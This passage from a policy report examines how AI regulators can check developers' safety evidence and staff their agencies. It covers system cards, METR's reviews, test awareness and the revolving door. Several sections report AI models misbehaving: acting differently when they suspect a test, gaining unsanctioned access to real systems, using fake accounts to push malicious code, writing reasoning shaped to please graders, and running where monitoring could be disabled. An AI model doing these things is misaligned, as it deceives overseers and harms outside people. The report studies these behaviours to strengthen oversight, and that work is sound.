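Researchers disagree about how much AI oversight can borrow from these industries. Kierans and colleagues describe one group that would apply existing controls from safety-critical industries with only minor changes. A second group finds that engineering methods from aviation and medical devices uncover hazards in AI systems, but thinks continuous monitoring after release is also needed. Kierans and colleagues side with a third group, which would choose a different tool for each kind of harm. They consider civil nuclear power the closest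 parallel for catastrophic risk, but acknowledge that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe are less clear.

Banking regulators could check banks' estimates by counting how many borrowers defaulted within the year, but AI regulators mostly lack an outcome they can count. With 10,000 loans, even a small bias in a bank's estimates can show up. If a developer estimates that its model has a very low chance of contributing to a catastrophe, a year without one is almost no evidence that the estimate is right. The banking method could still work for more common failures. For example, a developer could predict how often attackers will get past its safeguards, and outside testers could measure how often they do. But a developer that predicts common failures accurately may still be wrong about rare ones.

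Aviation's agreed numerical standards helped the Joint Authorities Technical Review find a questionable step in Boeing's safety analysis. The probability of a hazardous MCAS failure could be no more than one in ten million. Boeing assumed that the aircraft would be in the relevant flight conditions only one time in a thousand, so the system itself could fail as often as one time in ten thousand and still meet the standard. The panel objected that this was not the usual way to show compliance. An AI institute would find it harder to spot a similar step in a developer's risk assessment, because there is no accepted limit for comparison and no standard way to calculate the probability.

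Older regulators could also rely on decades of public expertise. Accident investigators had published their findings, universities trained aeronautical and nuclear engineers, and an inspector could work on similar equipment for much of a career. Von Knebel argues that traditional regulation assumed stable technology and transparent processes, and that AI has neither. The FAA first certified the 737 in 1967 and was still assessing versions of it half a century later, while an AI developer may replace its best model within months. Transparency is a weaker contrast, since neither Boeing nor the German banks were very transparent with their regulators.

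All of this suggests that AI bodies are more exposed to slanted information than the FAA or German bank supervisors were. But they have the advantage that software is much easier to test than an aircraft or a reactor. While the FAA could not endanger real flights to find out how ordinary pilots would react to MCAS, an institute with access to a model can run the same evaluation thousands of times, change the conditions and compare its results with the developer's before the model is released.

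The legal arrangements also differ, because no AI developer has formal authority to approve models on a government's behalf, whereas Boeing's employees had that authority for aircraft. The European system is closer to banking, since developers assess their own risks in the Model Reports they give the regulator. If developers behave like the German banks, they will likely make a series of defensible choices that all favor the developer, and their reports will rarely contain an obvious falsehood. A regulator that examines one report at a time will struggle to see that pattern.

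## What a regulator can check in developers' evaluations and system cards

If a developer slants its evidence as the German banks did, it is more likely to do so through its choices, such as which tasks to set its model and what result would count as dangerous, than through false statements, which a regulator will rarely catch it making. A regulator can find some of these choices by reading the system card carefully, but needs access to the model or to the company's internal records to examine the others.

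### One judgement about biological weapons

On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong protections against misuse in biology and hacking, but organisations have to apply for Mythos, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). In the system card, Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed the higher of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons.

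The lower threshold, CB-1, concerns known weapons. Anthropic explained in its system card for an earlier model, Mythos 5.1, that a CB-1 model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make one. A CB-2 model could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic had treated its Mythos models as CB-1 since June, so the decision in November was about CB-2.

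Part of the evidence came from an exercise in which people used the model on two demanding scientific problems, one on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one on rare-earth elements. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main results. No report from the exercise has so far scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released in September. Most participants (13 of 16 on the bacteriophage problem and 14 of 16 on the rare-earth problem) said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Anthropic also found that the model overestimated how new its ideas were and cited research that was only superficially relevant.

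The estimated time saved rose by almost 80 percent in seven weeks, while feasibility stayed low. Anthropic gave more weight to the model's poor judgement, which is reasonable if the threshold is about replacing experts. But a team with one good scientist might supply the judgement itself and still benefit from the speed. The participants' answers are weaker evidence than they look, because they are opinions from people who had just used the model. The sample was also small, so 13 out of 16 is consistent with a true figure anywhere from about 57 to 93 percent.

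Mowshowitz, a commentator who has reviewed many system cards, agrees that the model fell short of CB-2 but wants to know what score would have crossed the threshold. He also doubts that this method would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance. If Anthropic had announced beforehand that a feasibility score of 6 would count as crossing, any reader could have checked the result against that number. Without one, a regulator can only judge whether the company's explanation is reasonable.

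Earlier cards make the November judgement easier to assess. In June, Anthropic called its CB-2 judgement on Mythos 5 much less clear than for previous models, and thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The company reached the same judgement on Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 based its argument partly on the model's lack of improvement on several weaknesses that the company had considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1.

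By reading the four cards together, a regulator can see that the models, each of which fell short of the threshold, form a series of small steps. It then has to ask how many more such steps there can be before a model crosses the threshold. It also has to check whether the threshold has moved, since Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, updates the threshold for new weapons.

### Checks on the card, the model and the company's records

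A regulator could examine a claim like this one by looking at five choices behind it. The table gives examples of what a regulator could learn from each source.

| Choice | From the card | With access to the model | From internal records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | How closely they resemble the threat | Whether the model does better on new tasks | Which tasks the company tried and dropped |
| Elicitation | The stated time, tools and number of attempts | Whether more computing raises the score | Whether other set-ups gave higher scores |
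| Threshold | Whether it has a number, and whether the wording changed | Whether the model passes the regulator's own threshold | When the company set it, and who disagreed |
| Comparison group | Its size, expertise and working conditions | How a new group performs with and without the model | Individual scores and excluded participants |
| Omissions | Tests in earlier cards that are now missing | Results of tests the company never ran | Results the company had but did not publish |

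A system card can contain enough detail to raise doubts about whether a test drew out a model's full ability. In one CB-2 test of Mythos 5.1, which involved designing RNA sequences, Anthropic told the human participants to spend no more than two to three hours. The model had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and a million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write). A million tokens cost about $50, while two hours of a scientist's time at $150 an hour would cost $300. By that measure the humans had at least six times the resources, so the model might have done better with a larger budget. British tests have shown that results can depend heavily on the computing budget. But cost is a crude way to compare people with software, and only someone with access to the model can find out how much its score would rise.

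The number of attempts matters for the same reason. If a model completes a task in one attempt out of ten, it has about a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. An attacker who can recognise success will keep trying, so a system card that gives only the single-attempt rate understates the risk. A regulator can calculate the chance of success over repeated attempts if the card gives the single-attempt rate and the attempts are independent.

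Readers can also notice some omissions without any access. Anthropic let outsiders assess a near-final version of Mythos 5.1 for some risks, including its ability to act on its own, but disclosed no equivalent assessment for chemical and biological weapons. The company's judgement may still be right, but a regulator would be relying on Anthropic's word in the area where the company relies most on the opinions of a few experts.

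A developer may not know what its own records contain. On 30 July, after a search of about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to real outside systems during hacking tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. Staff found these transcripts in August while assembling material for METR, an American non-profit that tests advanced AI models. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases of similar severity.

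No test of the model would have revealed the January incident. If a regulator had asked in July for a list of incidents, it would have received an honest but incomplete answer. Anthropic noticed the gap while gathering raw transcripts for an outside body, which is a good reason for regulators to ask for records as well as summaries. In the wider search, Anthropic used Claude to review the 9.2 million transcripts that the first stage had flagged, so a regulator would need to know how often Claude misses such incidents before treating the result as complete.

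Expert readers also find ordinary mistakes. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic used a staff survey to help argue that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) found that the company had counted one missing answer as negative, and criticised the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had relied only on the report, but it agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. A regulator without such tests would have had to trust a weak argument or reject a conclusion that was probably right.

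### METR's review of Anthropic's misalignment claim

In October 2026 METR again agreed with an Anthropic conclusion without accepting the company's argument for it. Anthropic's August risk report had concluded that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims that its developer did not intend. The report's argument had eight parts, including claims that the models were unlikely to be good at acting covertly, that severe misalignment across many situations was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit much of the harm.

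*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. The METR reviewers called their review relatively lightweight, and they had less access than Anthropic has since described for independent evaluators. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review but did neither. METR made minor changes to wording and methodology after Anthropic's comments and kept all its conclusions.

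Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to the safeguards or to alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as its developer intends. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the same approach would reveal a higher risk.

The simplified calculation below uses invented numbers to show why the reason matters. Suppose that a catastrophe happens only if a model is misaligned, is capable of serious harm and escapes the safeguards, and that the probabilities can be multiplied.

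| | Trusts alignment and safeguards | Trusts limited capability |
|---|---|---|
| Model is misaligned | 1 percent | 20 percent |
| Misaligned model is capable of serious harm | 50 percent | 1 percent |
| Safeguards fail | 20 percent | 50 percent |
| Risk now | 0.1 percent | 0.1 percent |
| Risk if the chance of capability is 50 percent | 0.1 percent | 5 percent |

Both readers would call today's risk low. But if the next model is much more capable, the reader who attributed the low risk to limited capability should expect fifty times the risk, while the other should expect no change. A regulator that recorded only that the risk was low would miss this difference. If the regulator accepted METR's reasoning, it would ask for a new assessment whenever the models became substantially more capable, even if Anthropic had not changed its safeguards.

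Jurkovic and colleagues also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, which led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic did disclose in the public report that monitoring did not cover all of the models' work as agents and that there were simple ways to disable it. But it took the sensible precaution of leaving out the specific weaknesses, to keep them out of search indexes and training data, where a future model might learn about them.

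A regulator that receives unredacted reports, as the European AI Office does from companies that have signed its code, could read about such weaknesses itself, while one that receives only a summary would have to trust whoever wrote it. Even with the full reports, a regulator would need someone who can tell a minor gap in monitoring from one that undermines the company's argument.

METR's review is the expert judgement of three people who read a document and assessed its arguments, without testing the safeguards for the review. METR also depends on developers for access, and Anthropic's right of veto could have deterred criticism, although the published wording suggests it did not.

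### When the evidence stays private

METR's next review had access to much more evidence but could publish much less of it. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic shared extensive internal data on how far AI was speeding up the company's research. It then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the information could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose which of them depended on redacted material.

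A regulator would want to know how the public and private versions of the August report differed on one claim. The public version described a significant speed-up in Anthropic's research from AI, but not yet a doubling. The private version gave a central estimate of just below two for the speed-up factor. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the company thought this estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

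Both descriptions are accurate, but an estimate of 1.97 with a margin of error of even 5 percent runs from about 1.87 to 2.07, so it cannot show that the true figure is below 2. A regulator that saw only the public wording might think the figure was well below 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

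Because of the redactions, other experts cannot check most of the reasoning behind METR's verdict, and METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A regulator with a legal duty of confidentiality could receive the evidence without passing it to competitors. That would address Anthropic's reason for redacting it, though the regulator might find it hard to explain its decision in public.

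### Models that recognise a test

Even a complete and honest report can mislead if the model behaves differently when it detects signs of a test. Researchers call this detection test awareness or evaluation awareness. It matters most for alignment evaluations, which give a model an opportunity to misbehave and record what it does.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a version of Mythos 5.2 before its release and found that in 96 percent of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). In the underlying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) concluded that many of the properties that help monitors catch a misbehaving model were weakening, some faster than expected.

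Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 percent of the situations it takes to be real and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 96 percent of evaluations, testers will see misbehaviour in only 0.4 percent of them. If it suspects a test in only 20 percent of real situations, it will misbehave in 8 percent of them, 20 times the rate in the evaluations. The 0.4 percent figure would be misleading even if the developer published every transcript.

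Testers could count only the runs in which the model showed no suspicion. In this example, that leaves 40 of the 1,000 runs, and four cases of misbehaviour in 40 runs are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 4 to 23 percent. The model might also suspect a test without writing it down, so some of the 40 may need to be excluded too. Someone who has the model's weights can try to suppress the internal activity associated with suspicion and see whether the model's behaviour changes, but most regulators cannot do this.

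The British finding makes improvements between models hard to interpret. Help Net Security reported in November 2026 that in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment for testing, Mythos 5 used outside credentials or files in 39 percent of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in only 3.1 percent. The newer model also said it suspected a test more often than other recent Claude models did. Better training and greater suspicion could each explain part of the fall. The finding does not show that Mythos 5.2 behaved well because it suspected a test, since a model can consider that possibility and then act as it would have anyway.

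Anthropic and the British institute disagreed about the cause of a similar improvement. During the institute's hacking tests, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one case it used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a dispute over whether the reason was training or test awareness. A regulator is unlikely to settle the matter by reading a system card, since two expert teams that had studied the same behaviour could not agree on why it had improved.

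In its August risk report, Anthropic listed as one limit of its argument that test awareness might be more common than it believed. METR (2026) had made test awareness its main point of disagreement in its March review of an earlier report on Claude Opus 4.6. Unlike the German banks, which seem to have known about the risk they under-reported, a developer with a test-aware model may not know how the model behaves outside tests, so forcing the developer to disclose everything would not solve the problem.

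The biology results are less vulnerable to this problem, because they would be too low only if the model had deliberately underperformed. But an alignment result can mislead if the model behaves well when it thinks it is being watched.

### What reviews of developers' disclosures have found

Most research on developers' disclosures measures how much the companies publish. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored major developers for the *2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* on 100 indicators covering subjects such as training data, evaluations and how people use the products. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies were least open about their training data, their computing and what happened after release, which are also among the hardest for outsiders to reconstruct.

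The fall occurred partly because the 2025 edition of the index added indicators and assessed several companies for the first time. A high score shows only that a company published information, since the index does not test whether the information is accurate. A regulator could use the index to decide which companies to question first.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, asked experts to grade seven companies for its summer 2025 *AI Safety Index*. The highest overall grade was a C+, and only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported substantive tests for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale harm. The grades depend on the panel's opinions, but the finding on testing is easier to verify because anyone can check whether a company has published such tests.

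McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a more specific standard in *STREAM (ChemBio)* for reporting tests of a model's chemical and biological capabilities. They consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. Under the standard, a developer should explain why a test is relevant to a real threat, how it built and scored the test, how it elicited the model's abilities, how people performed on the same task and how the results affected its decision.

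An official with little background in biology could use such a list to find gaps in a card. For Mythos 5.2, the last item raises Mowshowitz's question about what score would have crossed the threshold. But a checklist can show only that an explanation exists. Someone still has to judge whether, for example, a bacteriophage task is a good substitute for work on a virus that infects people.

METR's 2026 reviews assess the arguments themselves, but only Anthropic's. In May, October and November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk under review was low or very low, but each time it found significant problems with the company's evidence or presentation. METR based its conclusions partly on its own tests in May and on the models' limited abilities in October. A regulator with only the company's report could not rely on either if a future model were highly capable.

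These reviews cannot show how a company decided what to write. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned by early October 2026 and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary.

Robinson's criticism of the culture and OpenAI's reply leave open whether any particular report was sound. A regulator could learn more by interviewing the people who wrote the reports, asking for drafts and finding out which warnings managers removed. It would have to do this while those people were still willing to talk and the drafts still existed.

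### What developers have revealed about themselves

Developers deserve credit for much of what these documents contain, since some of the reporting is voluntary and the legal duties to report are new. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, picks out several alarming disclosures from Anthropic's August report, including one about unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. Anthropic also disclosed that its grading during training had often put pressure on the models' chains of thought. A model under such pressure may learn to write reasoning that pleases the grader, and monitors then learn less from reading it.

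No outsider could have discovered these facts by testing the finished models. They show a regulator where to look, even if the rest of the report is too optimistic. System cards also contain unfavourable results. In the card for Opus 5.5, Anthropic reported that the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model tested in one set of agent tests.

Much of the evidence about reports concerns Anthropic because the company has been candid. It published long arguments and let METR criticise them, so experts found weaknesses that they could not have found in a two-page summary. If a regulator punished every admission, developers would learn to write shorter reports. However, a company that is candid about some failures may not be candid about others, and it may find it easier to admit a problem it has already fixed.

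### Two readers of the same card

An official with little expertise would learn from the Mythos 5.2 card that Anthropic considered the model dangerous enough to need biological safeguards but not capable of replacing rare experts, and that nothing in the exercise scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The official might be reassured by the low score or alarmed that 13 of 16 people said they needed the model, and would have no good way to decide which mattered more.

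An expert would notice that the estimated time saved had nearly doubled while the model's judgement remained poor. They would ask how teams without the model performed, whether more computing power would have raised the scores, and what result would count as CB-2. Before giving much weight to the model's good behaviour in the alignment sections, they would check how often it detected a possible test. They would also know that the card lacked the information to answer some of these questions, and could tell the regulator whether to request a new test or records.

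The official and the expert might both accept Anthropic's judgement in November. The official would probably have to rely on the company to announce that a later model had crossed the threshold. The expert could say in advance that a feasibility score of 6 or 7, or a team of non-specialists matching the bacteriophage experts, should reopen the question.

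## Secondees and recruits from AI companies

Someone who can read a system card critically has probably worked at a developer or learned from people who did. An agency can hire such people or take them on secondment, but they have past or future ties to a company it oversees.

### Secondees, recruits, contractors and leavers

Secondees bring the most current knowledge, because they come straight from a developer and can still call their colleagues there. But they take most of it with them when they leave, and the agency keeps only what they wrote down or taught to others. Six months spent learning how the agency works is a quarter of a two-year secondment, but only a twelfth of a six-year stay. Secondees also know that the developer will be paying them afterwards, which gives them a reason to avoid findings that would embarrass it. They may also go back knowing which tests the agency plans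 to run.

A permanent recruit brings much the same knowledge as a secondee. Facts about particular models go out of date within months, but skill at designing tests stays useful for longer, and a permanent recruit has time to teach it. The financial tie to the company ends if the recruit sells or gives up any company stock. The recruit may still have friends there or hold a grudge against the company.

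Contractors sell a defined piece of work, such as a set of hacking tests. The agency keeps the tests but may not be able to make new ones when models become too capable for them. Contractors want repeat business, so those that also sell to developers have a reason not to offend them.

An official who leaves for a developer takes knowledge of what the agency suspects and how it reaches decisions. The prospect of such a job may affect the official's work years earlier, from the time they first think about who might hire them. A recruit who plans to return to industry has the same incentive, even on a permanent contract.

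Agencies can also lend officials to companies. Singapore's public service leadership programme both sends officials to companies and brings industry staff into government, according to von Knebel. The officials return to their agency with new knowledge, though perhaps also with the company's view of which risks matter.

### What outside job prospects do to officials

The revolving door is the movement of people between regulators and the industries they oversee. One view is that it causes capture, because officials go easy on companies that might hire them. The other is that the prospect of a well-paid job makes officials work harder and learn more, because companies pay for expertise. Four studies from finance and patents tested these ideas, with conflicting results.

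The clearest support for the second view comes from a study of trial lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) followed 336 of these lawyers through 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. By the end of data collection, 31 percent had left for private law firms. The researchers looked at the damages the SEC collected, whether the case also led to criminal proceedings, and whether the lawyer charged the company's chief executive.

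Lawyers who later joined firms that specialised in defending clients against the SEC had been tougher on all these measures. Moving from the median to the 75th percentile of firm specialisation was associated with 28 percent more in damages, a 6.8 percent higher likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4 percent higher likelihood of a charge against the chief executive. The pattern appeared only among lawyers who joined specialist firms, which counts against the explanation that better lawyers both win more and get better job offers. If that were the reason, all the good lawyers who left should have been tougher.

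On some outcomes, however, enforcement was weaker among lawyers who worked in Washington or who later joined firms with many former SEC staff. The data also cover only cases in which the SEC filed charges, so they would miss a lawyer who favoured a future employer by not bringing a case.

deHaan and colleagues also looked at movement in the other direction, which matters more for an agency that recruits from developers. In a smaller sample of 195 pairings of lawyers and cases, those who had come from private law firms got no systematically different results from their colleagues. That is mildly reassuring, but these recruits came from law firms and not from the companies under investigation.

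Evidence from banking is broader and less direct. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, collected the online CVs of about 34,000 current and former American banking regulators. More regulators left for the private sector when enforcement was strict, and the number joining the agencies rose by a larger margin. The researchers reasoned that fewer should leave at those times if officials traded leniency for jobs. They think people join to learn complicated rules and leave to earn money from what they have learned, which they call "regulatory schooling".

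The schooling explanation fits, but so does the simpler explanation that banks in trouble with a regulator need people who understand it, however those people behaved in office. Total movements can't show how any official treated a future employer, and Lucca and colleagues describe their evidence as somewhat naive. Schooling also isn't necessarily good for the public, because officials who profit from knowing complicated rules may prefer to keep them complicated.

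*The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (Shive and Forster, 2017) studied what happened at financial firms after they hired former regulators. Among 994 publicly traded financial firms in its data, 31 percent had at least one director or senior executive who had worked for a regulator such as the Federal Reserve, according to *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*. On the day a firm announced such a hire, its share price rose by an average of 0.6 percent more than the industry's. Investors might have been paying for influence or for expertise. But in the following quarter, firm-specific share-price volatility was lower by about 7.5 percent of its mean, and the firm's leverage also fell.

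Shive and Forster found little sign of lighter enforcement or smaller fines in the two years before or after a hire. They could see just public enforcement, so they concluded only that any trading of favours was not flagrant. Hiring a good risk manager should also make a bank safer, so a safer bank is little evidence of how that person behaved as a regulator.

The evidence for capture comes from the American patent office. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) linked more than a million applications to the examiners who decided them. Law firms file most applications and also hire many examiners. Examiners granted 12.6 to 17.6 percent more patents to firms that later hired them. An examiner who would normally approve 60 of a firm's 100 applications would therefore approve about 68 to 71. Examiners who left also granted 6.2 to 11 percent more patents to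 other firms in the same postal area as their future employer, as if they were trying to improve their chances of being hired by several firms.

The patent office assigns applications within each specialist group roughly at random, so these examiners were probably not just picking easy applications. The favouritism was strongest in years when firms were hiring, and patents granted to a future employer received 21 to 27 percent fewer citations, a sign of lower quality. Of the four studies, this one has the best design for detecting favours, because it compares how the same examiner treated different firms.

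### Why tough officials can still do favours

The SEC and patent results can both be true of the same person. Suppose a typical inspector finds 10 faults in a company's safety case, while an ambitious colleague finds 14 at most companies but only 11 at the one she hopes to join. She is tougher than the typical inspector at every company, but more lenient than usual at the one she hopes to join. deHaan and colleagues mostly compared officials with their peers, while Tabakovic and Wollmann compared them with their own usual standard.

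The jobs also differ in how visible the work is. An SEC lawyer's work ends up in court records, where a future employer can judge its quality. A patent examiner makes thousands of small decisions, and supervisors are often so busy that they approve them without close review. The prospect of an outside job seems more likely to encourage effort when the work is visible and favours when it is not.

AI testers who hope to work for a developer may have reasons to be both rigorous and lenient. Publishing an evaluation that finds a flaw nobody else had noticed would greatly help a tester get hired. But testers also decide in private how long to keep trying to elicit a dangerous ability and whether a borderline result deserves a follow-up, and favouring a company in those decisions would be hard to detect. There are so few developers that nearly every company a tester assesses is also a possible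 employer, so a study like the patent one would have few other companies to use for comparison.

Companies also hire officials for what they know about government. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped shape the Trump administration's early AI policy, joined OpenAI in 2026 to lead a team on AI policy and the company's internal governance, according to Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026). Ball had often criticised both the industry and the government, so his hiring does not look like a reward for leniency. A company's advantage from such a hire may not last. *Caught in the Revolving Door*, which studied agricultural biotechnology firms and the US Department of Agriculture, argues that the benefit depends on when in the regulatory process the official moves.

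### Tech Force and its conflicts of interest

The American government has a scheme, Tech Force, for borrowing staff from technology companies, including AI developers. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which runs it, announced that the first partners included OpenAI, Google Public Sector, Meta and Microsoft. Companies can lend employees, who then return after two years, according to Axios' *Trump turns to Big Tech for AI government workforce* (2025). The government wanted to recruit 1,000 people, some from outside the partner companies, at salaries of $135,000 to $195,000. According to OPM, partners nominate employees for temporary service and help people who finish the programme move into private jobs.

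Secondees must take leave from their company and follow government ethics rules, but they can keep their stock. People who leave a company normally forfeit their unvested stock, which they have not yet fully earned. According to Nextgov's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists* (2026), the Justice Department cleared Tech Force staff to keep theirs while they work for the government. Nextgov also reported that the programme was due to take in managers from more than 20 companies, including OpenAI and xAI.

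Unvested stock gives a secondee a financial interest in official findings. A hypothetical secondee earns $165,000 a year from the government and has $1 million in unvested stock in a developer. If an official finding cut the developer's value by 10 percent, the secondee would lose $100,000, or about 60 percent of a year's government salary. A secondee with stock in a rival might gain from the same finding.

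Federal law already bars government employees from taking part in official decisions that would directly affect their own financial interests (Fortune, 2026). OPM's director, Scott Kupor, also promised guardrails, such as not letting people from companies make procurement decisions. Strict rules of this kind would protect the agency's judgement but remove much of the benefit of a secondment, because someone on loan from OpenAI knows most about OpenAI's models, which they should not be judging. A secondee could still teach general testing methods or work on another company's model, although that company may be a rival of their employer.

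Tech Force is meant to modernise the government's own technology, so it is only indirect evidence about companies lending staff to a body that tests their models. Few American examples of such lending are well documented. Even for Tech Force, when NOTUS asked the companies about their part, they expressed little more than a general interest in working with the government.

Governments can also borrow staff from universities. Ben Buchanan worked on AI policy in the Biden White House while on leave from Georgetown University, under a law that lets academics serve in government, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*. A professor returns to an employer that AI agencies do not regulate, but is less likely than someone from an AI company to have worked on an unreleased model.

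All secondees eventually leave, and von Knebel warns that temporary access to expertise can increase an agency's dependence if the agency doesn't build its own expertise. One precaution is to keep secondees out of management. AIP's *The Week of April 27, 2026* (2026) notes that a science agency has moved its "rotators", staff on temporary loan, into non-supervisory roles. This works only if the permanent managers know enough to supervise them.

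### Pay and the supply of recruits

The patent office is an example of an agency that loses staff to an ordinary pay gap. After two years, its examiners earn roughly $75,000 to $104,000, including bonuses, while a newly qualified patent attorney in private practice can make as much as $160,000. Tabakovic and Wollmann call this difference one of the main reasons for the office's high turnover.

Salary comparisons leave out the company stock that AI researchers receive. If the $1 million in the example above vests evenly over four years, the stock alone is worth $250,000 a year, more than the top Tech Force salary. Letting secondees keep their stock removes this recruiting obstacle but creates the conflict of interest. To avoid both problems, a government would have to pay far more or rely on people willing to give up the money.

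Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over fears about AI's dangers, two months before his stock would have started to vest, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). He pointed out that he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation of the company. In October, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning and a member of the British institute's advisory board, urged safety-minded staff to leave the leading developers, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

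If many followed this advice, agencies could recruit experts with weaker financial ties to industry. But people who resign in protest are not a random sample of researchers, and an agency staffed mainly by them might lean towards alarm, as one staffed by secondees might lean towards reassurance. Developers would also lose some of the employees most likely to insist on candid system cards, so the cards that agencies read would be less candid.

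Keeping recruits may be harder than finding them. Lucca and colleagues estimated that about 88 percent of American banking regulators who started in 1988 stayed for at least three years, compared with 64 percent of those who started two decades later. The median stay was six years, but regulators with a postgraduate degree stayed about two years less than others. Before the 2008 financial crisis, departures rose mainly when the economy was doing well. AI agencies are competing for staff with an industry in an investment boom, so they should probably expect higher turnover than the banking regulators had.

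### The removal of Collin Burns

An agency can also lose a recruit because of where they used to work. In April 2026 the US Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's testing centre. Within days the department replaced him with Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration.

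Accounts of what happened differ. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the department picked Fall while Burns was still going through the hiring process. An official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said only that the department had decided to move in a different direction. Representative Ro Khanna wrote in an August letter (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026) that the administration had ousted Burns four days into the job, and that many believed it did so because of its hostility towards his former employer. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* states as fact that the administration pushed him out over his ties to Anthropic.

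The timing makes that explanation plausible. Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, had declared the company a risk to the military supply chain. But Khanna is a political opponent of the administration, and the department did not give that reason in its statement to Mitchell.

It would have been legitimate to worry that Burns would favour Anthropic. He could have stayed out of decisions about the company, but then the director would have taken no part in judging one of the most important developers. If the objection was to Anthropic itself, no conflict-of-interest rule would have helped him. Other researchers considering leaving a developer for a government job may now wonder whether their old employer's political disputes will count against them.

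Burns was at the centre too briefly for it to absorb anything from him, so it lost a chance to gain expertise rather than expertise it already had. The instability also extends beyond recruits from developers. Fall resigned in July, after about three months, and the head of the centre's parent agency took over as acting director, Axios reported. The centre still had no permanent leader in November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

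### One expert or several

Britain's AI Security Institute has recruited more extensively. In mid-2026 its chief technology officer was Jade Leung, who had led the governance team at OpenAI and also advised the prime minister on AI. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, Chris Summerfield, had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The interim director, Adam Beaumont, came from the intelligence agency GCHQ. The institute says it also had more than 100 technical staff from companies, universities and non-profit laboratories.

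The number of experts matters because an agency with only one loses its expertise when that person leaves. If specialists leave at the rate of the later banking regulators, each has a 36 percent chance of leaving within three years, so an agency with one specialist has the same chance of losing all its original expertise. With three specialists who decide independently, the chance falls to about 5 percent. But people often don't decide independently. A budget cut, a change of government or a developer that hires a whole team can remove all three together.

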